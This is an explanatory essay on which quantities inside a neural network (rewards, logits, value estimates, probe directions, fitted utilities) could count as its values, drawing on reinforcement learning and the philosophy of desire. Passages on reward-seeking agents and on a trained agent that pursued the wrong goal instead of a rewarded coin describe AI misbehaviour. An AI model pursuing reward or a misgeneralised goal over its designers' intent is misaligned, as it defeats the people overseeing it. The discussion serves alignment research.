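# Which internal quantities of a neural network could count as its values

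## The quantities inside a network and the several meanings of value

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program performs well. Engineers and researchers call several of the numbers in and around a trained network its values, preferences or goals. For example, an agent that has learnt to play a game often has outputs that score the possible moves and another output that estimates how many more points the agent will earn. Its designers also chose a reward, the number that training was meant to increase. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers have found patterns of internal activity that predict which of two tasks the model will pick.

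These quantities can rank the same agent's actions differently at the same moment. The reward may be higher for one action while the estimate of future reward is higher for another, and the scores that determine which action the agent takes need not match either. Anyone who wants to know what the system is trying to bring about has to decide which quantity, if any, shows this. The answer matters for AI safety because a reliable way to read a system's aims would let people check them before the system acted on them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that the answer also bears on the welfare of AI systems.

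### What a network computes

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because all layers communicate through the residual stream, it is a natural place to look for anything that one part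 of the network computes and another part uses. The individual entries have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

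$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. The gap between two options' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Game-playing agents often have the same kind of output, with moves in place of tokens.

### Reward, return and the value function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, in response. Sutton and Barto define the standard terms in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook. The policy maps situations to probabilities of actions and is enough on its own to determine behaviour. Reward indicates what is good immediately, while the value function indicates what is good in the long run.

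Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formal definitions. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes delayed rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ under a given policy. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that situation and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy as well as on the world. For example, a winning chess position has a lower value for a player who is likely to blunder.

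In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Julia Haas uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and expected return. Drinking a cup may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Sutton and Barto likewise call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of reward, but they add that an agent should base its choices on values, not rewards.

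The environment or the designer supplies the reward, but the value function has to be estimated. Engineers train an extra output, called a value head or critic, to do this. It can be trained by waiting for the actual return and then correcting the earlier estimate. Temporal-difference learning makes the correction sooner, by comparing each estimate with the next one. Haas borrows an example from Sutton: if Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. During training, the return minus the value head's estimate is called the advantage. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

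### How a language model acquires its behaviour

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, adjusts the weights so that the logits favour the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three further steps OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT, whose methods it later reused for ChatGPT. The team first trained the model to imitate demonstrated answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the language model's weights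 so that the reward model scored its answers higher. Lambert notes that developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Later recipes leave out some of these parts. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the value network that PPO normally trains alongside the language model, and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. Lambert also describes recent recipes that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one by distillation. A finished chatbot may therefore never have had a value head, and in some cases nobody trained a reward model for it.

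### One agent at a junction

Even a very small agent shows how much the basic quantities can differ. The agent stands at a junction. Going left gives a reward of 1 on the first step and ends the episode. Going right gives no reward on the first two steps and a reward of 2 on the third. The discount factor is 0.9.

The Q-value of left is 1. The Q-value of right is $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$, because the reward arrives two steps later. Suppose the policy trained so far goes right 70% of the time. Its logits then differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The expected return at the junction is $0.7 \times 1.62 + 0.3 \times 1$, so an accurate value head outputs about 1.43.

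| Quantity at the junction | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the first step | 1 | 0 |
| Q-value | 1 | 1.62 |
| Logit, with left set to 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value head | 1.43 for the junction as a whole | (same reading) |

Left has the higher first-step reward, but right has the higher Q-value and the higher logit. The logits differ by 0.85 and the Q-values by 0.62, and the logit gap is not measured in units of reward. The value head does not rank the two actions, and its output does not match the return from any single trip, which is always either 1 or 1.62.

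Some of these quantities can also change while others stay the same. If more training raises the policy's probability of choosing right to 99%, the logit gap grows to about 4.6 and the output of an accurate value head rises to about 1.61, but the rewards and Q-values do not change. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 cuts the Q-value of right to 0.5, which makes left the better choice even though the rewards are the same. The two actions tie at a discount factor of about 0.71. At the original discount factor, an accurate value head outputs 1.8 after the agent's first step to the right, 2 just before the last step, and 0 once the reward has arrived, because no further reward is coming. If this output measured satisfaction, the agent's satisfaction would fall to zero when it received the reward.

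### Reading and changing activations

The junction agent's quantities all have a place in its design or its training. Other candidates are numbers that researchers extract afterwards. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some label:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here $x$ is a list of activations, usually from the residual stream, and fitting finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Gilg and colleagues applied the method to preferences. They repeatedly offered Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair it completed. From these choices they estimated a fitted utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model picks more often. They then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from the activations. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector.

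Steering is the matching intervention, in which the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs and observes how the behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues added their vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, which shifted the model's choices towards the first task.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) describe a different direction with a similar name. They studied conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule, and found the direction by subtracting the average activations just before an answer satisfied the rule from the average just after. They use "value" to mean the likelihood that the current attempt will succeed. Steering Qwen3-8B, an open model, along this axis changed how often it backtracked in its reasoning. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a third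 kind of probe, trained by temporal differences to predict the final reward, which makes it something like a value head fitted to an existing model. The three experiments used different labels (choices, progress and reward), so there is no reason to expect that they found the same quantity, even setting aside the limits of probing and steering.

### Five meanings of "value"

The word "value" itself causes some of the confusion. In mathematics and programming, a value is any number that a variable takes, whether or not any evaluation is involved. A transformer's attention layers, which move information between token positions, compute a "value vector" for each token. This standard term, used by Elhage and colleagues among others, can easily mislead, because the vector holds the information to be moved and has nothing to do with good or bad.

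In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected return, which is a forecast. The terms "value function" and "value head" use this meaning. Jiang and colleagues' likelihood of success is similar, but the probability of reaching a goal equals an expected return only when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and rewards are not discounted.

People also use "value" to mean reward itself, as when they say that a system values whatever its designers rewarded it for. Sutton and Barto encourage this reading to some extent, since they compare rewards to pleasure and pain and describe maximising total reward as the agent's sole objective.

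In economics, value or utility is a number that an observer infers from choices. According to *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, if a person chooses A over B, A has the higher value for that person. This inference does not establish whether such a number exists anywhere in the chooser. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes the formal use in economics, where value summarises a pattern of preferences, from the use in neuroeconomics, where the brain represents a value for each option and that representation helps cause the choice.

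Utility differs from expected return even when both concern the same decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a utility function, which describes how an agent values outcomes, from an action-value function, which describes how it evaluates actions given their likely consequences. If the right-hand corridor at the junction is blocked half the time, and a blocked trip earns no reward, the Q-value of going right falls from 1.62 to 0.81 and left becomes the better choice, although the prize is worth as much as before. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa goes further and holds, in a remark that appears in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, that values in economic choice and values in learning theory in principle "have nothing to do with one another".

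Finally, values can mean the things someone cares about, such as honesty, security or the welfare of a friend. Most people mean this when they ask about an AI system's values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses the word this way. It sorts the considerations in everyday dilemmas under four headings, including "Security & Stability" and "Benevolence & Connection", and computes how often a language model sides with one when another is also at stake. The values are these considerations, not the resulting numbers. Ouyang and colleagues make a related distinction when they say that their training method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense.

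A sentence can be true in one of these meanings and unsupported in another. For example, "The value at the junction is 1.43" is correct as a statement about expected return, but it does not imply that the agent cares about junctions or anything else.

### The candidates

Seven kinds of quantity could count as a network's values in the sense of what it wants, and which of them qualify depends on what one requires a value to do. The first is reward, both as a signal from the environment and as the score of a reward model. The second is the logits, together with the log-probabilities that softmax computes from them, which most directly determine the network's output. The third is the value head's estimate of expected return. The fourth is the quantity by which a network compares possible futures before it acts, if it has learnt to search. The fifth is utilities fitted to a record of the model's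 choices. The last two are directions in activation space. A preference direction, such as Gilg and colleagues' vector, tracks which options a model chooses, and a success direction, such as Jiang and colleagues' axis, tracks how well the current attempt is going.

In language models, it is also hard to say whose values an internal quantity represents. A model writes as a persona, by default a helpful assistant, and a prompt can replace that persona with one that makes very different choices. Gilg and colleagues found that the utilities of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the assistant, although the same weights produced both.

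## What a quantity would have to do to count as a value

Whether any of the seven candidates shows what a network wants depends on what wanting involves. Philosophers disagree about this, but their arguments are specific enough to yield tests.

### Preference, desire and value

A drug addict who hates the addiction is the usual example of someone who wants one thing and values another. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, analyses such cases using two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, here the desire for the drug.

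The philosopher Gary Watson explained the conflict without the two levels. Like Plato, he treated reason and appetite as separate sources of motivation. Reason produces judgements about what is worth doing, which a person would stand by in a calm and honest moment. Appetite can move the person against those judgements. On this view, the addict desires the drug but does not value taking it.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. If an addict always takes the drug, an economist with only a record of those choices would infer that the addict prefers it to abstaining, and would assign it the higher utility. The record would not show that the addict considers taking it a bad choice. A record of a network's choices has the same limitation.

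Frankfurt also describes a physician who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand patients better, but does not want to take the drug. So evidence that someone would like to have a desire is not evidence that they have it. He accepts that people can want something without feeling anything, without knowing it, or while believing that they do not want it. If so, a chatbot's statements about its wants cannot settle what it wants.

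Desire is the closest of the three terms to what people mean when they ask what a system is trying to bring about, so the conditions below are conditions for desire. A quantity that met them all could still resemble the addict's craving. Showing that a system values something in Watson's sense would also require evidence that it judges the thing worth pursuing.

### Four accounts of desire

The most widely held account of desire is motivational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives its simplest form, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a person who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Most defenders therefore hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that this defines desire by how it combines with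 belief to produce action, not by any feeling. Someone who accepts this account would search a network for whatever turns the network's expectations about consequences into outputs.

Warren Quinn's example of Radioman is a well-known objection to the view that being disposed to do something is enough for wanting it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes him as a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Radioman has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

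Evaluative accounts require what Radioman lacks, which is seeing something as good. On these accounts, to desire something is to believe that it is good or, in a version that Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie defend, for it to appear good. Stampe argues that people can consistently believe something is good when it does not seem good to them, but cannot consistently claim to desire it. One difficulty is that rats appear to want to escape from cats, though it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) makes the less demanding claim that minds compute with representations of states of affairs as better or worse, as well as with representations of the facts. To find a network's values on an evaluative account, one would look for an evaluative representation, which is an internal state that registers how favourable something is to the system.

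Other philosophers define desire through learning. Timothy Schroeder identified desires with the mechanisms of reward-based learning. He and Nomy Arpaly later claimed that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is anything that triggers this kind of learning. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and Juan wanted it, probably as a sign of approval.

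As Pober describes it, the brain's reward system computes both the reward received now and the reward expected next, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desire in the computation of received reward, whereas Pober locates it in the computation of expected reward. This matters for addiction, in which the reward system consistently overestimates how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addictive behaviour does not come from the addict's intrinsic desires. Pober's revision undermines that conclusion because it locates desire in the part of the system that addiction distorts. In an artificial agent, the counterpart of desire would be the reward on the original theory and something like the value head's estimate on Pober's.

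Both versions tie desire to a learning process that usually stops when training ends. Critics also object that, on a learning-based theory, a creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about them or doing anything to bring them about.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended a fourth, interpretationist account, which assigns desires to the whole system. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. No part of the system has to encode any particular desire. For example, a chess program that reliably exchanges pieces when it is ahead could count as wanting a simpler position even if no number inside it measures simplicity. An interpretationist would study behaviour across many situations and would not treat a failure to find a matching activation as evidence against the desire.

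### Whether language agents have desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, applied these accounts to language agents, programs that add stored memories, plans and goals to a language model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. The program records each agent's observations as sentences and uses the model to draw general conclusions from them and to make a plan each day. One agent, which began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked them what activities they would like.

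Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has a desire on nearly every leading theory. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about, and an interpreter could hardly make sense of its conversations without mentioning the party. The agent also satisfies Jerry Fodor's representational account, which requires internal states that have content, cause behaviour and broadly obey common-sense psychology, because the sentence stating its goal meets all three conditions. They accept that the result could differ on theories that tie desire to felt pleasure or define mental states by the details of human psychology.

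Patrick Butlin accepts that such systems are agents but denies that a stored goal is enough for desire. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the debate, Butlin takes Radioman to show that a state can combine with beliefs to produce action without being a desire. Butlin adds two requirements for desire. The process that selects actions must be able to succeed or fail at serving the agent's objectives, and it is uncertain whether this is true of a model that learnt by predicting text. The agent must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. The Smallville agents fail the second requirement because their designers fix their goals and the agents reflect only on their memories.

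Butlin's coherence requirement may describe typical human desires and not desire in general, so the dispute remains open. Either way, the Valentine's Day goal is stored in a text file, so it may be a desire of the agent but is not a quantity inside the neural network. To find such a quantity, researchers would have to examine what the model computes when it reads the sentence stating the goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models themselves, looking for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

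### Evaluating something and turning left by habit

Some internal states cause behaviour without evaluating anything. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposes two conditions for distinguishing these from states that do evaluate. The conditions are part of an account of experiences that feel good or bad, but they can be applied without deciding whether a system is conscious.

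The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad something is. Butlin points out that this always involves tracking some descriptive property, so the input condition alone cannot distinguish evaluation from description. The output condition is that the state motivates actions that amount to a stance towards the thing. Continuing an action, pursuing a state of affairs and approaching an object are favourable stances, while stopping, avoiding and withdrawing are unfavourable ones.

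Butlin's contrast case is a creature conditioned to turn left whenever it reaches a junction. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left is not a way of pursuing or avoiding the junction. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that evaluative states feed into further processing rather than causing actions directly. If the agent at the junction in the previous section had learnt only this habit, its score for "left" would predict the turn and help to cause it, but nothing in the agent would have to represent the left-hand reward as worth having.

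AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a value network that rates possible future positions, and those ratings change the probability of the moves that lead to them. Butlin treats these ratings as evaluations even when no reward arrives and no learning takes place. A deep Q-network, which outputs a Q-value for each available action, is a less clear case. Butlin compares its outputs to feelings of motivation because they come at the end of the evaluation process and do not feed into anything further.

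### The six conditions

The following six conditions bring these arguments together.

1. Predicts choice: the quantity is higher for the options that the system goes on to choose.
2. Tracks evaluation: when the system comes to favour a fixed option more or less, the quantity for that option changes to match.
3. Drives choice: changing the quantity from outside changes what the system chooses.
4. Is distinct from belief: the quantity does more than register what is the case or what is likely to happen.
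5. Concerns ends: the quantity attaches to something the system pursues for its own sake, and not only to steps on the way.
6. Has a stable owner: some identifiable system or character has the quantity and keeps it from one situation to another.

Gilg and colleagues required an evaluative representation to meet the first three criteria, and they tested whether their preference vector did. The other three come from the philosophical literature.

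### Predicting, tracking and driving choice

A quantity can hardly show what a system wants if it is unrelated to the system's choices, but the relation holds only when other things are equal. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may still want to stay in bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose desire for a child's welfare stays equally strong while their readiness to act on it varies with mood and tiredness. An unwilling addict may even take the drug every time despite wanting to be free of it. Strictly requiring a value to predict choices would therefore rule out real desires that other desires always outweigh. A fair test needs many choices, including some in which the strongest competing desire is absent.

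A quantity can also easily predict something by accident. The reading on an outdoor thermometer predicts whether the heating is on in nearby houses, but the thermometer does not affect the heating or evaluate anything.

The tracking condition separates evaluation from description. Gilg and colleagues use the example of ice cream, which a system may represent as good or as cold. Someone who has just eaten three portions probably finds a fourth less appealing, although it is as cold as the others. A quantity that represents appeal should therefore fall, while one that represents coldness should stay the same.

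It is difficult to establish that the evaluation has changed without relying on the system's choices, which the quantity is also supposed to predict. Experimenters usually change an instruction or some other part of the context, which may change both the evaluation and the description of the situation. Some wants, such as an unconditional aversion, may also never vary, which would leave the experimenter with no change to track. If a quantity stays the same while the system's preferences shift, that is therefore strong evidence against it, but it should not be ruled out just because there was no shift to test.

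To count as a value, a quantity must drive a system's choices, because a quantity can follow choices without contributing to them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* shows that whether a quantity meets this condition depends greatly on which behaviour it is supposed to drive. The study first measured which outcomes seven language models preferred, such as saving more lives or adopting particular policies. Each model then wrote for an imaginary competition whose prize was funding for an outcome from the top or bottom third of its own ranking. The four tasks were essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese, and a panel of three language models judged the writing.

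None of the models wrote reliably better on any task when the prize was an outcome it preferred. Larger differences in fitted utility did not reliably raise the win rate either. The estimated slope was 0.0040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. The models were able to write better, since telling them to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks. They also did worse overall when the prize was harmful, such as research into biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups.

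One reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful prizes affected the writing even though the prompts had the same form, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because training against harmful requests could lower the quality even if the model didn't believe the prize was real. The result at least shows that a number can summarise which outcomes a model picks from a list of options without predicting how hard it works for them, so a claim that a quantity drives choice should specify which choices it covers.

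The condition also excludes desires that no action could serve. People can wish that they had never been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. Defenders of the motivational account often classify these as mere wishes. Excluding them matters little for a safety check, because a want that could never affect behaviour could not make the system dangerous. It might matter more for questions about welfare.

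### Distinct from belief

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) distinguishes beliefs, which represent how things are, from desires, which represent a goal or rank several possible goals. Philosophers often call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is mistaken if it does not match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. A model that becomes certain a disaster is approaching should raise its estimate of the disaster's probability, but this does not mean it wants the disaster.

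Beliefs can cause behaviour in a way that looks like desire. In an example of Stampe's, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief makes the player serve that way. The belief is about the double fault and helps cause it, but the player does not want to lose the point. A quantity can therefore influence behaviour without being a desire.

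The main objection to this condition is that a desire may be a belief that something is good. Many people find it natural that judging a school meeting worth attending is enough to motivate them to attend. David Lewis argued that treating desires as beliefs conflicts with standard decision theory, because beliefs and desires respond differently to the same information.

A simple case shows the problem. A parent thinks there is a 50% chance of attending the meeting and, independently, a 50% chance that attending would be good. Attending counts as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not, so at first its desirability equals the parent's belief that it is good, and both are 0.5. The parent then learns that at least one of the two statements is true. The belief that attending is good rises:

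$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{attend or good}) = \frac{0.5}{0.75} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Decision theory calculates the desirability of attending by averaging over the possibilities in which the parent attends. The news rules out none of those, and attending is still good in half of them, so the desirability stays at 1/2. If the desire were identical to the belief, it would have to equal both 2/3 and 1/2.

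Some philosophers have reformulated the claim in response, and others doubt that decision theory captures what matters about desire and goodness. The condition does not depend on who is right. It excludes quantities that only represent facts or forecasts, but a belief that something is good could still meet it. The hard cases in artificial agents are Q-values and similar estimates of future reward, which the agents also use to select actions.

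### Ends and means

An intrinsic desire is for something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is for something wanted as a means. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A realizer desire is for something that would count as an instance of an end. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to complain to a noisy neighbour, since not complaining can be an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it.

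The distinction between means and ends matters because a system drops a means that no longer serves its end. An agent might rate a key highly only because it opens a door, and ignore keys once the door is open. Someone who inferred from the rating that the agent wanted keys would wrongly expect it to keep seeking them. In a devaluation test, psychologists make an outcome less attractive and check whether the behaviour that leads to it stops.

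Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that only those that use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something like act for reasons. A system that does not represent consequences at all may have no internal counterpart to the distinction between ends and means.

Economists generally don't use the distinction. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) look for the preferences that best rationalise a language model's observed choices. In games where one player divides a sum of money, most of the models favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was higher than is typical in experiments with people. An economist could object that if such an estimate predicts a model's choices, describing the model as having ends explains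 nothing more.

This is a good objection as long as circumstances stay the same. But when Cook and colleagues hid the social context of the problem, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. Perhaps the models had an aversion to inequality that the reworded problem no longer triggered, or perhaps equal splits had been a way of meeting social expectations. These explanations fit the original choices equally well but predict different behaviour in new situations. Safety checks are mainly for new situations, which is a reason to keep the condition.

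### A stable owner

A desire always belongs to someone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a thing has no mental states if another agent's beliefs and desires about each of its movements explain that movement. This excludes a marionette, because the puppeteer's intentions explain everything it does. They argue that language agents pass this test, since no designer has beliefs about their particular outputs.

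The boundary of the owner is not always clear. *Desire homuncularism* argues that a genuine mind is more like a volunteer club than a corporation, in that its parts constitute its goals and do not merely serve them. Replacing an employee doesn't change a corporation's aim of making a profit, but a club's aims shift as members join and leave, because they arise from what the members want. Personas complicate the question for language models, since the network and the character it is producing are both possible owners.

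Stability is the easiest requirement to challenge. A sudden wish for an ice cream that passes within a minute is a real desire, and some philosophers hold that only desires active at the moment are real. Stability is therefore a condition for calling a desire one of the system's values, not for having the desire, because people use the word "values" for concerns that persist. The requirement also has a practical purpose, since reading a system's aims during a test is of little use if they are different the next day. There is no sharp threshold for how long a quantity must last.

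### A thermostat

A thermostat is a useful test of the conditions because few people believe it wants anything. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C and the room is at 18°C. The relevant quantity is the dial setting minus the room temperature, here +2°C, and the heating comes on whenever it is positive.

The gap between a thermostat's dial setting and the room temperature predicts what the thermostat does. It also tracks something like evaluation: if someone turns the dial down to 16°C while the room is at 18°C, the gap becomes −2. Altering the gap switches the heating on or off, so it also causes the device's behaviour. A thermostat can therefore meet the three conditions that Gilg and colleagues used, at least if switching the heating on counts as a choice. The dial setting is arguably also distinct from belief, as required, because it specifies a target rather than reporting the temperature.

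The thermostat fails on ends because it has no representation of what the heating does, so it cannot treat heating as a means to a warm room. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets colder. Ownership is also doubtful, because the setting records what the householder wants. Butlin's contrast also counts against the thermostat, because the gap between the set and measured temperatures operates a switch directly and no further processing uses it.

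The four accounts give different reasons for denying that the thermostat has desires. On the motivational account, it has none because it has no beliefs about which actions would work, although the simplest version of that account does not require beliefs and implies that it has one. Two other accounts exclude it because it does not represent warmth as good and does not learn from reward. Interpretationists have more difficulty excluding it, because treating it as an agent that wants 20°C predicts its behaviour perfectly. Dennett's answer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, is that talk of beliefs and desires must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because its wiring diagram is enough to explain what it does.

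The conditions do not carry the same weight under every account, so a network quantity could qualify on one and fail on another.

| Condition | Motivational | Evaluative | Reward-based | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts choice | Required, other things being equal | Expected but not essential | Expected but not essential | Required of the interpretation, not of an internal quantity |
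| Tracks evaluation | Not required | Required | Only through what counts as a reward | Only in behaviour |
| Drives choice | Required | Expected but not essential | Not required; must drive learning | Not required of any part |
| Is distinct from belief | Required | Disputed | Required | Required of the roles in the interpretation |
| Concerns ends | Not required | Not required | Required for intrinsic desires | Only where it helps to explain behaviour |
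| Has a stable owner | Owner required; brief desires allowed | Owner required; brief desires allowed | Required for standing desires | Required, as a pattern in the whole system |

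## Reward signals and reward-model scores

Designers choose a reward to express what they want an agent to do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the reward alone does not show what the agent itself wants. On this view, an engineer who gives a robot a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin cannot conclude from the reward alone that the robot wants points, or that it wants a tidy room.

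### What reward does to a network

Turner claims that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Reward's role in training is to change the network, so Turner suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" and denies that it is a kind of utility function, which would measure how good each outcome is. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

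Reward comes from outside the network that chooses the actions. A person, a piece of code or a separate reward model computes it, and the network usually never receives it.

The next premise is that reward acts after the behaviour, by changing the weights. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, the change is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $A$ for the advantage. The last term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more probable. Suppose the agent at the junction goes right and earns a return of 1.62. Its value head had estimated 1.43, so the advantage is 0.19. If the only weights are the two logits and the step size is 0.1, the logit for right rises by $0.1 \times 0.19 \times 0.3$, or about 0.006, and the logit for left falls by the same amount.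 The reward affects only the size and sign of the change, so the update would be the same whatever the reward had been for.

Finally, these changes need not give the network any representation of reward. While the robot tidies, its activations carry information about the rubbish in view and how to pick it up, so training strengthens the computations that use this information. If the room has blue walls, few people would expect the robot to end up caring about them. Turner sees no more reason to expect it to care about reward, unless it was already thinking about reward when it acted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known agent that learnt to run to the right, although its designers had rewarded it for collecting a coin.

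One reply is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that pursue it. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about doing so. Also, if an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal, and seeking red objects.

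Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end with a reward-maximising policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it, so a huge reward many steps away eventually affects the agent's current choice. Turner objects that the conditions of these theorems do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

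The argument is persuasive for an ordinary policy-gradient agent. If engineers reversed the sign of the reward after training, the agent's next action would be the same, so the reward does not drive its choices. Someone who inferred the coin agent's goals from its reward function would expect it to turn back for a coin behind it, and would probably be wrong.

Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, and leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

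### Agents that receive reward as an input

The premise that reward stays outside the agent is false for some planners. A Go program can simulate a game to the end and apply the rules to see who won. If a programmer changed the rule for winning, a program that relied on such simulations would choose different moves without any retraining, because the reward function drives its choices. But many planners do not use the reward function itself to evaluate plans. *Reward Function Design*, a guide to the subject, notes that complex plans in agents with a learned critic generally depend on the critic's estimates, which can diverge from the reward in unfamiliar situations.

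Reward can also influence a network without changing its weights. Suppose engineers train two networks to choose between two slot machines, and keep switching which machine pays. One network receives no input, while the other receives its past choices and their payouts. Training ends while the left machine is paying, and then the right one starts to pay instead. The first network keeps choosing left, but the second switches to the right machine after a few failures, even though its weights are fixed. Critics of Turner use cases like this to show that a training method that involves no planning can produce a network that pursues reward.

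Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can do this too. After each answer, they gave the model a number labelled "Reward", and they included all earlier answers and rewards in the next prompt. The answers improved over the rounds on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, and performance dropped when they left out the rewards. They concluded that the models were optimising the reward.

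*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by falsifying the rewards. One condition inverted them, so that the worst attempts had the highest numbers, and others used random numbers or none at all. A model that maximised the reward in its prompt should do badly with inverted rewards, but Qwen-3.5-9B still did much better on all three benchmarks than it did without any past attempts. Its improvement was almost the same with random or missing rewards as with true ones.

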